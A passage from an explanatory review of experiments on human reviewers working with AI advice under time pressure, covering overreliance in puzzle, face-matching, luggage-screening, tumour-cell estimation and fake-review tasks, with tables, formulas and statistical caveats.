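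The same method also gives the extra time that deciding first takes for each fault avoided. With the clock visible, people took 14 seconds longer per alien when they decided before seeing the advice than when they saw it first, and their overreliance was 15 percentage points lower. That is about 4 minutes of extra work per fault avoided at the experiment's error rate, and about 31 minutes at a 5% error rate.

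Like the break-even estimate for the puzzles, both calculations assume that people would treat a better or worse AI the same way. They also leave out false flags. Swaroop and colleagues measured scores, speed and overreliance, but not how often people rejected the AI's best advice.

### People who overrely and people who don't

The averages combine people who behaved very differently. Swaroop and colleagues split the participants in half by how much they overrelied on the AI. The half a person was in during the first ten minutes predicted which half they would be in during the last ten, both with and without the clock. Personality questionnaires only weakly predicted which half a person would be in.

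The less overreliant half scored higher with the AI than either people alone or the AI alone. The more overreliant half did not reliably beat the AI. This difference is partly true by definition, because a person who accepts faulty advice loses points. But the result was much the same when the researchers sorted people by their overreliance in the first ten minutes and scored them only on the last ten.

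Slowing the overreliers down seemed to help them on hard puzzles. Under time pressure, they scored 55% on these puzzles when the advice came first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. On easy puzzles, answering first took them longer without making them more accurate. The less overreliant half generally did about as well either way and was usually faster with the advice first. These figures come from the mixed condition alone, which probably had only about two dozen overreliers, and the researchers called the analysis exploratory.

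Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues followed this up in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (2025), using the same aliens and the same clock. The 147 participants met occasional known-answer items on which the AI was deliberately wrong. Responses to two of these items were enough to identify overreliers with 92% accuracy. That figure may be somewhat too high, because accuracy was judged against a grouping based on the first half of the shift, which included the known-answer items themselves.

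In a second experiment with 526 people, the researchers used two such items to sort people by how much they overrelied on the AI, then adjusted the help for each group. Overreliers saw the advice first when the AI was confident and got no advice when it was uncertain. They scored 3 points above the AI, compared with 3 points below it when they always saw the advice first. The less overreliant group did not improve significantly with its own version, and neither did participants overall.

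The gain for overreliers also depended on the simulated AI being "uncertain" exactly when its advice was wrong, so the system could hide every wrong answer from the people most likely to accept it. A real AI is sometimes confident and wrong, and people would still see those errors if the system hid only its uncertain answers.

Early habits lasted in this study too. In the first experiment, less overreliant people spent ten minutes with a random mix of arrangements. Afterwards they accepted 22% of the wrong advice but 58% of the second-best advice, which suggests they checked whether the AI's answer was valid and then stopped looking. In the second experiment, the random mix ended after about six minutes, and those who then got the personalised help accepted 41% of the wrong advice. The researchers think these people had too little time to learn to check. If so, the first few minutes of a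 reviewing job may be a bad time to rush people.

Another attempt to tailor the help had broader success. According to Harvard's engineering school, two experiments with 316 and 964 people tested software that chose the form of help based on the person's skill, how much they enjoyed thinking and the AI's confidence. People made more accurate decisions with it than when they always got a recommendation and an explanation.

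### Hurrying the first answer or the second look

In a decide-first review, a deadline can limit the time people have to give a first answer or the time they have to weigh the AI's suggestion before giving a final one. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) varied these two limits separately in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, using problems that involved spatial reasoning and estimating how many objects there were.

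People with more time for the final decision were more likely to follow the AI. The effect of more time for the first answer depended on the task. People generally stuck with their first answer, so rushing the final decision mostly preserved it, which helps if that answer was right and hurts if the AI would have corrected it.

Time had the opposite effect in an older study where the advice came first. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020; journal version 2022), Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues asked 47 online workers to predict whether students would pass a class, based on details such as absences and past failures. The workers first practised on 15 students and learned the right answer each time. They then judged 36 more with an AI's prediction in view. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each and couldn't move on early. For eight of the students, the researchers reversed a correct AI prediction.

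People rejected 48% of these planted errors when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. Rastogi and colleagues see this as evidence that more time weakens anchoring on the AI's answer. However, nobody in this experiment worked without the AI, so we can't tell whether the extra time reduced anchoring or just made people better at the task.

Extra time also did little to help people catch the errors that the researchers had not planted. The AI was right about 21 of the 36 students, and its 15 errors were the eight planted ones and seven of its own. On the 28 unaltered cases, people disagreed with it only about 10% of the time, whatever the time limit. That is fewer than three cases per person, so on average they must have missed more than half of the AI's own seven errors. More time seems to have helped only with the planted errors, which people had the knowledge to catch.

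The second experiment, with 479 people, gave weaker evidence that extra time alone helps. Some people had 25 seconds for cases where the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds where it was high. They caught 37.5% of the AI's errors on low-confidence cases, compared with 36.4% for people who had 17.5 seconds for every case. Another group had the same 25 and 10 seconds but could also see whether the AI's confidence was low or high, and they caught 43.8%. No group saw the confidence without the adjusted time limits, so seeing it may account for all of the improvement.

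People working without the AI, who also had 25 seconds per case, were right on 61.8% of those same cases. Seeing the AI's wrong prediction therefore lowered accuracy by about 24 points.

Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, suggest that anchoring may explain both sets of results. People in a hurry stay close to whatever came first, which was the AI's prediction for Rastogi's participants and their own answer for Cao's. The alien experiment fits this explanation only in part. Under time pressure, overreliance rose clearly when the advice came first, as expected from anchoring, but it also rose slightly when people decided first, although anchoring on their own answers should have lowered it. However, participants were rushed in both stages, and people may be readier to give up a rushed first answer.

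### Doctors, and a real chatbot

None of these experiments tested professionals, but Mastrianni and colleagues asked 35 surgeons, physicians and other trauma-care providers to decide, in limited time, whether simulated patients needed a life-saving intervention. The providers were more often correct when AI gave them a summary of the patient's information with recommendations than when they had no AI, although some of the recommendations were wrong. The recommendations appeared at the end of each case, when many providers had already formed a view, so the setup was close to asking them to decide before seeing the AI's advice. Because everyone had a time limit, the study can't show how the limit affected their decisions.

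The newest experiment used a real chatbot, GPT-4o, instead of a simulated AI, and an essay instead of short puzzles. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people from Prolific seven documents about a polluted town and asked them to argue for or against a company's settlement offer. People had 10 or 30 minutes, with access to the chatbot for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none. The essays earned points mainly for valid arguments, references to the documents and judgments about which sources to trust.

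| Chatbot access | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third only | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third only | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

People given 10 minutes did significantly better if they had the chatbot from the start than if they got it late. With 30 minutes, those who got it late did better, but the differences between individual groups were small enough to be due to chance. The evidence is much stronger for the overall finding that the best time to get access depends on how long people have.

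Zhi and colleagues did not plant errors in the chatbot's answers and found none in their own testing, so their scores measure the quality of people's work, not how often they caught errors. Their measure of how well people judged the trustworthiness of documents is closer to reviewing. Given 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout judged 34% of the documents correctly, compared with 44% for people without it.

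The 10-minute group with late access did worst, even worse than people with no chatbot. They had only about the last three minutes to question the chatbot, read its replies and revise their essays, and 38% could not use it effectively.

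## Matching faces and searching luggage in seconds

At passport control, a person may have to approve or overrule a machine within seconds. Some authorities aim to process each traveller in 40 to 70 seconds, and software increasingly helps compare the traveller's face with the passport photograph. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) tested how well people use such software when they see the faces only briefly.

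### Two, five or ten seconds with a pair of faces

The researchers recruited 129 Americans through Prolific, few if any of whom matched faces for a living. Each person judged 78 pairs of photographs, half of which showed the same person twice. Each pair stayed on the screen for 2, 5 or 10 seconds, with 26 pairs at each limit. In this decide-first design, participants answered "same" or "different" and said how sure they were, then saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system and gave a final answer. The researchers truthfully told them in the instructions that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

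| Viewing time | Right before advice | Right after advice | Gain | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 14.8 points | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 13.8 points | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 12.2 points | 14.8% |

Hua and colleagues show unaided accuracy at each limit only in a graph, so the first column of percentages is calculated from the averages they report. People usually need 5 or 6 seconds to compare two unfamiliar faces, so only the 2-second limit gave them much less time than they normally take.

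The advice helped at every time limit, and significantly more at 2 seconds than at 10. People with 2 seconds were 4.8 points less accurate than people with 10 before the advice, and 2.2 points less accurate after it.

People also changed their decisions more often at 2 seconds, nearly always to agree with the system. Hua and colleagues' explanation is that people with less time made more mistakes, so they disagreed more often with a system that was usually right. The reported figures suggest that people were no more deferential when they had less time, since they switched to the system's answer in roughly half of these disagreements at every time limit.

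### Whether more errors got through

The system made only two errors at each time limit, calling one matching pair different and one mismatched pair the same. The researchers created these errors by taking the pairs that were hardest for a real face recognition network to classify and reversing its correct answers. These pairs were also hard for people, whose first answers seem to have been right only about 45% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing.

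When the system was wrong, people who had seen its answer were right only about 27% of the time, so they accepted roughly 73 of every 100 errors. In about 55 of those 73 cases, they had already made the same mistake before seeing the system's answer. In the other 18, seeing it led them to change a correct answer to the wrong one.

Hua and colleagues had predicted that this damage from the advice would be greater when people had less time. Accuracy on the error pairs fell by 44.4% of its starting value at 2 seconds, 45.3% at 5 seconds and 31.1% at 10 seconds. These differences were roughly in the predicted direction but could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29).

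Accuracy on the error pairs, averaged over first and final answers, was still significantly lower when people had 2 seconds than when they had 10. Together with the larger relative drop, this implies that people missed more of the system's errors at the shorter limit. The experiment does not show whether having less time made people easier to mislead or only made them worse at comparing faces.

Two errors per limit are too few to answer that question. The 129 people made 258 decisions on error pairs at each limit, but the advice could only mislead someone whose first answer was right, which happened about 115 times. The gap between 31.1% and 44.4% therefore amounts to about 15 decisions, all on the same six pairs of faces. Relative drops can also exaggerate a difference, because a 20-point fall is a 44% drop from 45% but only a 31% drop from 64%.

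A better test would include 20 errors at each time limit. Keeping the system 92.3% accurate would then require 780 pairs in total, which would take more than three hours at these participants' pace.

An earlier experiment by the same team gives another reason for caution. It was a large, preregistered study with the same aim. The results tended in the direction the researchers expected, but none of the effects was statistically significant. They thought the faces had been too easy, since people did unexpectedly well without help, so they chose harder ones for the second experiment.

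The photographs also disappeared before participants saw the system's advice. Participants could take as long as they liked to answer, but they had to rely on memory and could not look again if they disagreed with the system. A passport officer can look again because the traveller is still there. The experiment shows how people review advice when they have seen too little of the evidence. They may respond differently when the evidence is in front of them but they have no time to use it.

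### Guns and knives in luggage

In a German experiment on airport screening, *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) asked 45 novices to look for a gun or knife in X-ray images of bags. Some had up to 5 seconds to search each bag and the others had up to 10. After a glimpse of the whole image, participants could see only the part inside a small window that they moved with the mouse. This let the researchers record how much of each bag they inspected.

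For half of the bags, an automated aid indicated beforehand whether there was a threat. It was right 85% of the time. In each set of 60 bags, half of which held a weapon, it raised eight false alarms and missed one weapon.

People judged 90.4% of bags correctly when they had 10 seconds and 83.7% when they had 5. The shorter limit raised the share of weapons they missed by 9.4 points and the share of harmless bags they stopped by 4.0 points. Part of the rise in misses may come from the scoring, which counted running out of time as answering "no threat". In a signal detection analysis, people with 5 seconds were worse at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones and required more evidence before reporting a weapon.

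The aid did not make up for the lost time. Accuracy fell slightly but statistically significantly, from 88.3% without the aid to 86.3% with it, and people showed no sign of relying on it more when they had only 5 seconds. Rieger and colleagues note that in earlier experiments with much tighter limits, people did rely more on an aid under time pressure and performed better as a result. Here the aid was no more accurate than the people it advised, so they had little reason to rely on it.

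The aid missed only one in 30 weapons, though, while people with 5 seconds missed about 15%. An airport that cared mainly about missed weapons might want hurried screeners to open every bag the aid flagged, despite the false alarms.

The shorter limit also made people depend on where they expected a weapon to be. The aid flagged whole bags without marking a location, but the researchers put 70% of the weapons in the same quarter of the image. People found weapons equally often in all four quarters when they had 10 seconds, but with 5 seconds they were 4.8 points less accurate when the weapon was in one of the other three quarters. Airports could check for this habit using the fake weapons they already insert into images to test screeners.

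### Advice before or after the search

The aid in that experiment gave its answer before people searched, which may explain why it helped so little. *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020) had compared the two orders in two luggage experiments with time limits of 4.5 and 9 seconds. When the advice came first, the shorter limit harmed performance with or without an aid. When people saw the advice after inspecting the bag, the shorter limit harmed only those who had no aid.

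The face-matching results fit this pattern, since the advice came second and removed more than half of the gap between 2 and 10 seconds. People can use advice that comes after a hurried answer to correct it, but when the advice comes first, they still have to search in a hurry and may stop early. In the 2021 luggage experiment, people searched less of the harmless bags when they had the aid. However, Rieger and Manzey tested the two orders in separate experiments, so other differences between the experiments could have contributed.

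Hua and colleagues describe a later, similar test by Rieger and Manzey that used medical X-rays. Time pressure made people worse at the search, but a highly reliable aid reduced this effect. When they were short of time, people with the aid searched less of the image, which Hua and colleagues interpret as a sign of greater reliance. People using the aid still did worse than the aid would have done alone.

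### How a reviewer can make a good system worse

The same thing happened with the faces. The system alone was right 92.3% of the time, and people who had its advice were right 78.9% of the time. They knew how accurate the system was and could have scored 92.3% by copying it.

Hua and colleagues attribute the shortfall to people missing the system's errors and overturning its correct decisions. Only the overturned decisions can make the result worse than the system's alone, because missing an error leaves the system's wrong answer in place.

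A short formula shows how the two combine. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *f* the false-flag rate and *d* the detection rate. If there are only two possible answers, so that rejecting a wrong one always gives the right one, the reviewer's final accuracy is

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*d*

This is higher than *a* only if

*d* / *f* > *a* / (1 − *a*)

An AI that is right 92.3% of the time gives 12 right answers for every wrong one. To correct more answers than they spoil, reviewers must therefore reject wrong answers at more than 12 times the rate at which they reject right ones.

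The participants fell far short of that. Their reported decisions imply a detection rate of about 27% and a false-flag rate of about 17%. In every 100 pairs, they corrected about two of the system's eight errors and overturned about 15 of its correct decisions. Even if they had caught every error, that many false flags would have limited their accuracy to about 85%.

Overconfidence helps to explain the false flags. When people called their first answer definite, it was right only 73.9% of the time, yet they switched to the system's answer on 6.7% of those pairs. When they said they were guessing, they switched about 30% of the time. It is sensible to switch less often when more confident, but even their most confident answers were far less reliable than the system's.

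People can do much better with easier faces and more time. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, left the photographs on the screen and set no time limit. In one arrangement, 86 people saw the AI's answer alongside each pair of photographs. In another, they answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. The rates in this table are calculated from the published figures.

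| | AI alone | False-flag rate | Detection rate | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues, all time limits | 92.3% | 17% | 27% | 78.9% |
| Kokje and colleagues, advice always shown | 92.5% | 6% | 72% | 92.3% |
| Kokje and colleagues, advice only on disagreement | 92.5% | 4% | 62% | 93.2% |

Showing the advice only when people disagreed with the AI helped them perform slightly better than the AI, although the difference between the two arrangements was not statistically significant. People also missed more of the AI's errors, because no advice appeared when their first answer matched the AI's mistake.

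Skill probably explains much of the large difference between the two studies. First answers were right about 88% of the time in the study by Kokje and colleagues, compared with 65% in the study by Hua and colleagues. The visible photographs, the unlimited time and a bonus for the top tenth of performers may also have helped, but nobody has tested these differences one at a time.

Averages also don't show that some reviewers are very good. In a separate set of experiments, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) found that 40 of 94 people were more accurate than the AI when they had its advice but weren't told how reliable it was (*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*). But 30 of the 94 were more accurate than the AI without any advice, so the advice may have made little difference for many of the 40.

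### The same result in hundreds of experiments

Many other tasks show the same shortfall. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores vary, to compare unlike tasks. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

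The result depended on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. Adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone when the AI was better, but when the person was better, the pair beat the person alone by 0.46. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from an earlier study, where the AI was right 73% of the time on both. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. They classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. The researchers think this is probably because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

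That explanation fits the face-matching results but not the luggage experiment, where people were slightly more accurate than the aid. The aid still made their performance worse.

The problem persists with newer AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the analysis in *AutoAnalysis* for generative AI, which produces text and images. Across 171 comparisons, people working with AI did worse, by 0.35, than whichever of the two did better alone. AI agents found and read the papers for this analysis, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.

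*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) re-examined the studies behind the first analysis and found that most had left out features that help people learn, such as telling them whether they were right. It also found tentative evidence of better results in the studies that gave feedback, but those studies may have differed in other ways.

When people do gain from AI, it seems to be mainly because they adopt its correct answers. In the face experiment, people switched to a correct answer on about 15% of pairs and to a wrong one on about 1.4%, which accounts for the whole 13.6-point improvement. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found the same on questions where the AI had low confidence. Its help raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's own 37.7%, mainly because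 they adopted its correct suggestions.

An employer could also have people and software judge the faces independently and use a statistical rule to combine their ratings, instead of asking the person to settle disagreements. Kokje and colleagues cite earlier research in which combining the ratings of one trained facial examiner with those of an algorithm gave perfect accuracy. The software's answer doesn't influence the examiner, who also can't overturn it on a hunch.

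### Impostors at a real border

Half of the pairs in the face experiment were mismatches, but few travellers carry someone else's passport. When Kokje and colleagues cut the share of mismatched pairs from 50% to 10% and 5%, overall accuracy did not change significantly, but people were more inclined to answer "match". Experience may not protect against this. Passport officers are often no better than novices at matching unfamiliar faces, although specially trained facial examiners are better.

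The software's errors would be different too. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* notes that evaluators often test commercial systems at settings that allow only one false match per million comparisons. The remaining false matches are likely to involve people who look alike, so a reviewer would struggle to spot them. A reviewer could more easily see that, say, a mask or an injury had stopped the software from recognising a genuine traveller. An officer might therefore let through many travellers whom the system had wrongly refused, but also most of the impostors it had accepted.

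## Pathologists estimating tumour cells under a time limit

Pathologists diagnose disease from tissue samples, and they often have to estimate what percentage of the cells in a sample are tumour cells. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, tested how an AI's advice and a ten-second countdown affect these estimates. Their 28 participants worked with such samples for a living, unlike the novices who judged faces and luggage under time limits.

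Laboratories test tumour DNA for mutations to help choose a patient's treatment. Every sample also contains healthy cells, and if too much of the DNA comes from them, the test can miss a mutation in the tumour. A pathologist who overestimates the percentage of tumour cells may therefore approve an unsuitable sample, which can lead to a false negative. *Estimating Tumor Proportion in Smear Slides for Reliable Molecular Analysis* points out that underestimating the percentage can lead to an unnecessary second biopsy.

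Counting cells one by one would be more accurate, but it takes too long for daily practice. In *Neoplastic cell percentage estimation in tissue samples for molecular oncology* (Dufraing, van Krieken and colleagues, 2019), ten experienced pathologists who were asked to agree on a procedure recommended estimating the percentage by eye, in steps of ten per cent. Such estimates are difficult because large tumour cells stand out more than small immune cells, although both contain similar amounts of DNA. In *The estimation of tumor cell percentage for molecular testing by pathologists is not accurate* (2014), nine pathologists judged 47 lung samples. For samples with less than 20% tumour cells, too few for a reliable test, 27 of 72 estimates (38%) were high enough to approve the sample for testing.

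### The same twenty images, two weeks apart

Rosbach's participants were 25 pathologists, two pathologists in training and one colleague who was not a doctor. They first estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images without AI. Two weeks later they judged the same images again, this time seeing the AI's estimate and coloured dots marking the cells it had detected. In each round, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the images. Timed images blurred after three quarters of the time, but the software still accepted late answers.

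The researchers used the errors of a working AI model instead of planting their own. The model had been trained on one collection of breast cancer images, and they applied it to images from three collections, including one of bowel cancer. It was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. These errors are more realistic than planted ones, but the researchers had less control over their number and size.

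Three papers analyse this experiment, so their results do not count as three separate findings. *Stuck on Suggestions*, published in March 2026, states that it extends the researchers' analysis of the 2024 data. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, the companion paper on confirmation bias by Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), describes the same images and procedure. It also reports the same number of participants, with the same mix of ages, jobs and experience, and nearly identical figures for how much they relied on the AI.

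Nobody judged the images a second time without the AI. People can easily give different estimates when they look at the same image twice, so some of the changes between rounds may have had nothing to do with the AI's advice.

### How often wrong advice won, and how large the errors were

Rosbach and colleagues counted cases of automation bias using a threshold of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells needed for one common method of DNA sequencing. An estimate counted as correct if it was on the same side of the threshold as the true percentage. They recorded automation bias when a participant's unaided estimate was correct but the AI's estimate and the participant's estimate with the AI were both wrong. For example, if the true figure was 20%, a pathologist might say 15% alone, then see the AI's 35% and say 30%.

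This happened in 38 of the 560 estimates people made with the AI, or about 7%. In 29 other cases, correct advice led people to fix a wrong first estimate.

| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, working alone | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error, with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Correct estimates overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
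| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |

Wrong advice overturned a correct estimate 19 times each with and without the countdown. These counts are too small to rule out a large effect. A rough calculation that treats the cases as independent suggests that the countdown could have cut such reversals by almost half or nearly doubled them.

The errors were larger under the countdown, and Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made the bias more severe. They did not test this difference statistically because they had so few cases. The published averages and spreads give a 95% range from errors about 4 points smaller under the countdown to 21 points larger, so chance could explain the difference. The figures also measure how far the final estimates were from the truth, which is not quite the same as how far the AI had moved them.

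A larger error does not always do more harm. If a sample contains 15% tumour cells, estimates of 30% and 50% would both lead a laboratory to run a test that needs at least 25%. The size of the error matters more when the laboratory interprets the result. Dufraing and colleagues explain that if the estimate is too high, the laboratory may wrongly conclude that only some of the tumour cells carry a mutation.

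The experiment used images from public collections and affected no patient's care, although The Pathologist, a trade magazine, quoted a report that described the 7% figure as "real patients receiving wrong answers". The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including those for which the AI's advice was right, so it doesn't mean that the pathologists resisted 93% of the AI's errors. If the AI was on the wrong side of the line for four of the 20 images, for example, the pathologists had at most 112 chances to be misled, and were misled at least a third of the time. Rosbach's online repository contains the anonymised data, so other researchers could work out the actual rate.

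The average error was significantly lower with the AI, although everyone used it in the second round, when they had already seen the images once. The AI also seemed to reduce the effect of the countdown, which raised the average error by 1.7 points without the AI and by 0.5 points with it, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.46).

Comparing each expert with themselves makes it possible to detect a shift across many estimates with only a few participants. It helps much less with overturned estimates, which averaged fewer than two per person. The study put a countdown on each sample, whereas time pressure in a laboratory comes from the number of samples waiting. Participants saw no medical history, and the researchers acknowledge that participants may have taken less care than they would at work.

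### Moving towards the AI's number

A reviewer who gives a percentage can accept part of the AI's advice. A pathologist who would have said 20% might see the AI's 40% and settle on 30%. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the researchers treat this as anchoring and model the final estimate as a weighted average:

final estimate = *w* × AI's estimate + (1 − *w*) × own estimate

In the example, *w* is 0.5. The researchers estimated the two weights separately with a statistical model and got 0.44 for the AI's estimate and 0.55 for the person's own. The AI's weight was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it.

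The researchers also calculated how much each person relied on the AI, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (copying it). The average rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.017). This is the experiment's best evidence that time pressure changed how people used the AI's advice.

However, the measure also counts changes that move away from the AI. Someone who estimated 20% alone and 10% after seeing the AI's 40% would score 0.25. If the countdown only made people's estimates less consistent, it could therefore raise the score without making anyone defer more.

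The weights may also overstate the AI's influence. Suppose a pathologist's first estimate was too low and the AI's was about right. A second look alone might have brought the pathologist closer to the truth, and so to the AI's estimate, but the model would count all of this movement as the AI's influence. Measuring how much of the 0.44 reflects real influence would require a group that judged the images twice without help.

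Even if the influence was real, giving the AI nearly half the weight may have been reasonable. Its estimate was closer to the truth than the person's own in 297 cases and further away in 234. People were also less accurate on their own under the countdown, so it made sense to give the AI somewhat more weight then.

The pathologists seemed to distinguish good advice from bad. The AI's weight was 0.74 when its estimate was closer to the truth than theirs and 0.30 when it was further away. Some of this gap would probably appear without any advice, because people's worst first estimates tend to improve on a second look. *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* found that endoscopists also followed correct advice more than incorrect advice, but the incorrect advice still did some harm.

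### When the AI makes the same mistake as the doctor

The count of automation bias excludes cases where the pathologist was already wrong and the AI agreed. The AI's agreement can make the mistake harder to notice. In their companion paper, Rosbach and colleagues treat such agreement as a source of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes.

The researchers selected cases in which the final estimate was more than 5 points off and the person's first estimate, the AI's estimate and the final estimate all erred in the same direction. In these cases, for each extra point between the person's first estimate and the AI's, the final estimate was 0.61 points further from the AI's.

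That result alone does not show confirmation bias, because someone who always gave the AI 39% of the weight, whether or not it agreed with them, would produce the same figure. The researchers therefore compared how much weight people gave to advice close to their own mistaken estimates with how much they gave to advice further away.

| | Weight on AI's estimate | Weight on own estimate | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
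|---|---|---|---|
| AI within 15 points of own estimate | 0.60 | 0.25 | 3.87 |
| AI more than 15 points away | 0.43 | 0.47 | 3.24 |

Pathologists gave more weight to the AI when its estimate was close to their own mistaken one (0.60 versus 0.43), and they felt more confident. But the 0.60 comes from only 78 estimates and has a standard error of 0.17, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Feeling more confident when a second opinion agrees is reasonable if the two opinions tend to be wrong in different ways, but it is a problem when the same images mislead both the AI and the pathologist.

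The researchers had expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias. They concluded that it did the opposite, because the 0.61 figure, when split by condition, was 0.65 without the countdown and 0.56 with it. This difference may simply reflect the greater reliance on the AI. Under the weighted average, the two figures mean that the AI got 35% of the weight without the countdown and 44% with it, close to the rise from 0.41 to 0.48 in the March 2026 paper. The data do not show that hurried pathologists became more open to advice that contradicted them.

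### Whether experience protected them

More experienced participants relied on the AI less. *Stuck on Suggestions* divides them into four experience groups, from under five years to over 15, and reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up. Other things being equal, the most experienced group would score 0.18 lower than the least experienced. However, the least experienced group had only two people, while the most experienced had 15.

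The reliance score also does not distinguish good advice from bad, so it cannot show whether lower reliance protected anyone from bad advice. The researchers acknowledge that experienced pathologists may underuse accurate advice. In *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis even though the AI agreed with it.

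Participants who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less (p = 0.05). Those who were more confident in their AI-assisted estimates relied on it more, but this does not show that confidence led them to rely on it, because agreeing with the AI may have made them more confident.

Evidence from other medical fields is mixed on whether experts resist wrong advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, cites studies in which experts were less likely to follow it. But in *AISIM*, a test of radiologists and general practitioners, the AI influenced participants even when its top three suggestions were all wrong, and experience made no significant difference. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, radiologists missed 2.7% of abnormal chest X-rays without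 AI, but 20.7% to 33.0% when the AI wrongly labelled them normal.

The closest comparison is *Pathologist Computer-Aided Diagnostic Scoring of Tumor Cell Fraction* (Frei, Oberson and colleagues, 2023), in which 69 pathologists at an online Swiss seminar did the same kind of task without a time limit. The AI in this study was more accurate, with an average error of about 4 points. Participants changed 69% of their estimates after seeing its advice, and 71% of those changes brought them closer to the truth. On the two images where the AI was furthest off, the average estimate moved about a point further from the truth.

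Years of experience made no significant difference to how accurate these pathologists were or how much they changed their estimates. Frei and colleagues suggest this may be because pathologists get little training or feedback on the task in their daily work. Those with more than 20 years' experience were, however, more confident in their estimates.

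## Bonuses, penalties and a time limit in judging fake reviews

Reviewers at work may risk losing money as well as running out of time. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) tested both kinds of pressure on the same 302 people, all American workers on Prolific. Haduong and Smith revised the paper in August 2025, giving it a new title and a different conclusion.

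Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Half of the reviews came from travel websites, and online workers had invented the other half. Each person judged 24 positive reviews of 45 to 120 words in a decide-first design. The AI was a real classifier that had been right on 86% of reviews in testing, but Haduong and Smith chose the 24 reviews so that it was wrong on half. They did not tell participants how accurate it was, and they gave no feedback after two practice reviews.

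### Three ways of paying for the same work

Everyone judged eight reviews under each of three pay schemes, in random order.

| Scheme | Right answer | Wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus | +$0.50 | $0 | $0.50 |
| Bonus and penalty | +$0.50 | −$0.80 | $1.30 |
| Bonus with a time limit | +$0.50 within 30 seconds, otherwise $0 | $0 | $0.50, or nothing after 30 seconds |

Anyone could earn these bonuses, unlike in schemes that pay only the top performers.

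The penalty made a right answer worth 2.6 times as much as it was under the plain bonus. If rereading a review raised the chance of a right answer by 5 percentage points, it would be worth 2.5 cents under the plain bonus and 6.5 cents with the penalty. For someone who values their time at $20 an hour, that would justify about 4.5 extra seconds in the first case and nearly 12 in the second.

People may also dislike losing money more than they like gaining it, which is why Haduong and Smith expected the penalty to make them more careful. But their comparison cannot isolate the effect of that dislike, because the penalty also put more money at stake. In an example from the economist Jonathan de Quidt, a job that pays $100 plus a $100 bonus for reaching a target pays the same as one that offers $200 minus a $100 penalty for missing it. If people work harder in the second job, only the wording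 can explain it. The equivalent test here would have been to credit people with $0.50 for each review and take it back if they were wrong.

The penalty also meant that most people could expect to lose money on the reviews they judged. A right answer earned $0.50 and a wrong one lost $0.80, so a person had to be right more than 61.5% of the time (0.80 / 1.30) to make money. Someone who was right 55% of the time would lose about 8.5 cents per review on average. But the researchers topped up anyone who earned less than $20 an hour, which would have softened the penalty for people who knew about the guarantee and expected to do badly.

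### Taking right advice and resisting wrong advice

Haduong and Smith used two measures besides accuracy. Relative AI reliance is how often a person switched to the right answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often a person kept their first answer when it was right and the AI was wrong.

Suppose that, of the 24 reviews, a participant first judges correctly half of those the AI gets right and half of those it gets wrong. The participant starts out wrong on 6 reviews that the AI gets right and switches to the AI's answer on 2 of them, which gives 33% on the first measure. The participant starts out right on another 6 that the AI gets wrong and keeps the right answer on 5, which gives 83% on the second. If no other answers change, the final score is 13 out of 24, or 54%.

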